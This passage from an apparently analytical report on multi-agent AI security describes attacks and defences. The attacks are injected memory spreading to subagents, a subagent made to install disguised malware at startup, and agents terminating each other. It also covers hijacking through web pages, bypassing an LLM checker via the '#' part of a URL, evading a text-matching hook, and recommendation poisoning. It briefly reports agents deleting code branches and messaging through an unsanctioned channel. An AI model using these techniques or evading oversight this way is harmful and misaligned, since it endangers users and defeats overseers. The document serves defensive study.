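| Inherited memory | told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then started a subagent to tell jokes about history | the subagent also read out the file when it saw the word |
| Missing resource access control | told a subagent to run a malicious program disguised as an audio file and add it to the computer's startup programs | the subagent obeyed, and the program ran again at the next login |
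| Diverging memory | had the main agent check that a file said "SAFE" while a subagent changed it to "COMPROMISED" | the main agent recorded the file as verified |
| Unauthorized termination | told one subagent to stop another that was tracking the price of bitcoin | the first subagent stopped the second |

Inherited memory is the most serious of these for a team of agents. If every subagent gets a full copy of its parent's context, one instruction injected into the main agent reaches them all. Later changes to the parent's memory do not reach a running subagent. Cai and colleagues call the inheritance "live" because the subagent reported text that they had added to the file after the subagent started, but it had read the file again, so the test shows only that it had inherited the rule.

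Because of that delay, an operator who discovers an attack might delete the malicious instruction from the main agent while subagents that started earlier continue to follow it. The "SAFE" file demonstration shows a related problem, in which a file changes after an agent has checked it. An attacker could do the same in the supplier system by altering the Researcher's summary after the Validator had approved it.

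By default, OpenClaw gave subagents all tools except four used to manage sessions. When the command line was enabled, even a subagent whose only task was to tell jokes could run programs. The researchers gave the subagent its harmful instructions directly, so the test shows that OpenClaw did not limit the subagent's access to the command line, but it does not show that text on a website would have led it to run the program.

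Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and the main results held for all five. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework, which is plausible because the permission check is missing whichever model runs the agent. But they don't report the number of attempts or the success rate for any model, so it is unclear whether some models resisted the attacks more often than others.

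Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Hermes. Both start each subagent with a prompt for its role instead of a copy of the parent's context, so an injection spreads only if the parent passes it on. The attack by one subagent on another does not apply to these agents because they lack the long-running type of subagent that carried it out. The researchers attribute these advantages mainly to missing features rather than deliberate security design. Neither agent strictly limits tools by role, and corrections don't reach subagents that are already running.

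These findings do not show that Hermes is safer overall. In Dash and colleagues' laboratory tests, poisoned memories affected later sessions far more often in Hermes than in OpenClaw. A company choosing between the two would need to test its own configuration against both kinds of attack.

### Repairs that nobody has yet tested on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues propose a central registry for tool and termination permissions. When an agent starts a subagent, the software records which tools the subagent may use and which agents it may terminate. These permissions cannot exceed the parent's, much as in *DelegateGuard*. They also cannot change afterwards, so an attacker cannot expand them by manipulating the subagent. However, an operator who becomes suspicious cannot withdraw a single permission and would have to stop the subagent altogether.

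A subagent with command-line access might bypass the registry by stopping another agent's process directly instead of through the official termination function. Cai and colleagues want the parent to approve every termination, whatever the method, but software can enforce this only if it can inspect the command.

For inherited memory, Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments and giving each subagent only the segments its role permits. The joke-telling subagent would then not receive the "popcorn" rule if the rule's label restricted it to the main agent. They leave accurate labelling to future work.

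For outdated information, they propose a shared log of changes. If a subagent received an item *c* at time *t*₀, the item is still valid only if

the log contains no revocation of *c*'s segment at any time *t* > *t*₀.

As written, this log would not have exposed the altered "SAFE" file, though they argue that it would. The log would record the alteration as an update, but the formula checks only for revocations. The check would have to cover both, as ClawMMU's counters do when an owner corrects or revokes a source. The software would also have to run the check itself when the agent acts, since a compromised agent might ignore a warning.

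### Demonstrations on Google's agent framework

The security company Trail of Bits used Google's Agent Development Kit to build pajaMAS, a set of small vulnerable systems. Its *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) starts from the control-flow hijacking attack that Triedman and colleagues discovered. The basic version of pajaMAS reproduces that attack with a web-browsing agent and a code-running agent, and other versions add memory, loops between agents and a security check.

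The memory version of the attack needs two web pages. The first contains an instruction for the browsing agent to save a "user preference" for sending any code it finds straight to the code-running agent, without asking for confirmation. The second contains the code. Trail of Bits recommends allowing only predefined values in memory where possible, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather agent. This works for simple preferences, but the supplier system couldn't store new addresses that way.

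The attack is harder to trace because the code-running agent can publish web pages that the browsing agent can read. In the demonstration, code on an outside page creates a second page on the user's machine, and that second page plants the false preference. A defence that labelled pages only by their address might treat the second page as internal, even though the attacker chose its contents.

Another system used a language model to check web content for attacks. Trail of Bits bypassed it by hiding an instruction after the "#" sign in the web address, a part the model did not check. The company concludes that security checks belong in the software that coordinates the agents, not in a single agent or at a single entry point. It considers capability-based designs such as CaMeL the most promising defence.

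Trail of Bits deliberately made these systems vulnerable, so they show mistakes developers could make with a real framework, not flaws in a particular product. The company did not measure success rates. The examples are most useful as test cases that developers can run against their own defences.

### Attempts to plant advertising in memory

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

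Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance. Free software such as the CiteMET package makes the buttons easy to add.

The figure of 50 is the number of different prompts, not altered memories. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instructions, or how many recommendations changed. It published a query that customers can use to search their own records for clicks, but no results from it. It also did not report the total number of links examined, so readers cannot calculate how common the practice is.

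Microsoft used a fictional website to show that an assistant could save such an entry. It noted that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer worked on its own Copilot. The harms it describes, such as a finance chief who spends millions on a poorly chosen supplier, are hypothetical. The report is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not that these attempts have changed anyone's decisions.

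This method is hard to stop with defences that use labels, because the company's text arrives as if the user had written it. TMA-NM, ClawMMU and PerMIT all trust the user's input. To stop the attack, they would have to treat a prompt from a link as outside content, even though the user clicked the button.

Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes the deletion of remote code branches. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. A system's real topology may therefore differ from the declared one.

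### Approvals and subagents in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an ordinary subagent starts without the user's conversation history, according to the company's *Create custom subagents*. This avoids the full copying seen in OpenClaw. The exception is a fork, which reuses the conversation's prompt and gets exactly the parent's tools. Most subagents also load the project's instruction files, so an attacker who altered one of those files could still influence many subagents.

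A subagent inherits most of its parent's tools unless a developer specifies which ones it can use. It may therefore be able to run commands, edit files and read web pages even if its task requires none of these. The built-in subagents for searching code and for planning cannot use the editing tools.

Permission modes determine when Claude Code asks the user for approval. If the main agent runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, its subagents do too, even if the developer has set a stricter mode for them. If the main agent has to ask for approval, a developer can still let a subagent edit files without asking. The subagent then has more freedom than its parent, which *DelegateGuard* would not allow. Claude Code does prevent a subagent from skipping all prompts when its parent cannot skip them.

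A developer can also restrict a custom main agent to a list of subagent types it may start. But Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's own definition, so the list controls only the first step in a chain of delegation. A separate deny rule can block particular subagent types.

For finer control, developers can add a hook, a program that runs before each tool call and can block it. Anthropic's example hook is meant to let a subagent read a database but not change it, so it blocks commands containing words such as "INSERT" or "DELETE". The hook examines only the command's text, so a command that runs a saved file of database instructions could get past it.

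Hooks can also fail without blocking anything, whereas a reference monitor has to run on every access. On macOS and Linux, this happens if the developer forgets to make the example script executable. If a subagent's definition comes from a project folder that the user has not marked as trusted, Claude Code ignores its hooks but still runs the subagent. This rule protects users from malicious hooks, but it also removes any protection legitimate hooks would provide.

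According to Anthropic, users approve commands that can modify their system in manual mode, while a classifier model reviews actions instead in auto mode. Anthropic says fixed deny rules are applied first, so the classifier cannot override them. This matches the order recommended for the supplier system, where a policy is applied before a reviewer. But when no fixed rule applies, the classifier's approval may be enough for an action to run, and an attacker who fools the classifier then faces only the limits of the sandbox.

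According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission modes control whether it asks for approval before running a command, while its sandbox restricts what the command can reach once it starts. The sandbox may therefore still provide some protection if a user approves a harmful command by mistake. Anthropic also requires approval for certain dangerous deletions in every mode.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests may be legitimate, so the figure does not prove that users approve them carelessly. It suggests that users see many harmless requests for each harmful one, which makes the harmful one easier to miss. TMA-NM, PerMIT and ClawMMU would face the same difficulty wherever they rely on a person's approval.

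Subagents can also have a persistent memory folder. At the start of a task, Claude Code adds up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file to the subagent's system prompt. Dash and colleagues suggest that similar automatic loading may be a reason Hermes is vulnerable. Turning on memory also enables tools for writing and editing files, so a subagent meant only to review code gains tools it does not need for the review.

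Anthropic recommends storing this memory with the project, where colleagues can share it through version control. A false entry in one person's copy could therefore reach everyone's agents. Colleagues may notice it in review, but only if they check memory files as carefully as code.

### Memory checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June, Microsoft (2026) described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for prompt injections and remove them before Copilot saves a memory. When Copilot makes an explicit request to save something, another check compares the request with what the user intended. Both checks rely on interpreting text, so a false account number could pass if no suspicious instruction came with it.

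Other controls are structural. Copilot keeps each organisation's data separate and applies the same security policies to memories as to mailbox data. It also logs memory updates. These logs don't prevent bad entries, but they can help security staff find suspicious changes, work out when they were made and connect them with other events.

Microsoft illustrates the risk with a hypothetical scenario in which hidden instructions in a shared document take effect days later and alter Copilot's memory. It bases the scenario on vulnerability reports from Johann Rehberger and two other researchers. Its design principles include giving memories clear information about their origin and having fixed software control access to them. Microsoft presents these principles as a guide to its investments, so they do not establish that every memory in Copilot already has a complete record of its origin.

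| Task | Control in a product | Research design |
|---|---|---|
| Giving tools to a subagent | Claude Code passes on most tools unless the developer lists fewer | *DelegateGuard* never gives a subagent more authority than its parent has |
| Approving a risky action | Claude Code asks the user, or a classifier in auto mode | TMA-NM requires two independent trusted sources or fresh approval of the exact action |
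| Saving a memory | Copilot uses classifiers to remove malicious text | MemLineage signs the entry and records its sources |
| Using a memory later | Claude Code adds part of the memory file to a subagent's system prompt | PerMIT hides untrusted entries from the main agent |

The research designs focus more on where a value came from, while the documented product controls focus on tools, approvals and suspicious text. The table cannot show which approach prevents more harm, because documentation and laboratory results are not directly comparable.

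Even a count of blocked memories would not show how much harm Copilot's classifiers had prevented, since some of those memories might never have influenced an answer. Microsoft could get a better estimate by replaying the blocked memories in isolated test accounts with the classifiers switched off and counting how many caused a harmful action.

### Industry guidance on specific controls

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for advanced AI developers. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions and confirmation before irreversible actions. It also supports fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the agent's context can override. For the underlying infrastructure, it refers to existing security standards, including those of NIST, the US standards agency.

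The Frontier Model Forum warns that some forms of human approval may create only an illusion of oversight, because people may click through requests without reading them and many agents working in parallel can produce more decisions than anyone can review. It suggests granting permissions for a single task and withdrawing them afterwards, but notes that this would be inconvenient for recurring work such as daily calendar updates.

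Another proposed safeguard is to prevent any agent from combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. Security practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email agent has all three if it can read messages from strangers, search a private inbox and send replies. Restricting replies to approved recipients would make it harder for an attacker to steal data.

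In a team of agents, applying this rule to each one separately is not enough. In one of the pajaMAS demonstrations, the browsing agent reads a malicious page and private medical records, then puts the records into a program. The code-running agent runs the program and sends the records to the attacker.

In the supplier system, bank details could similarly move from the Executor's log through the Researcher into a search query. To prevent this, a company has to apply the rule to every group of agents that can pass data to one another, including through memory.
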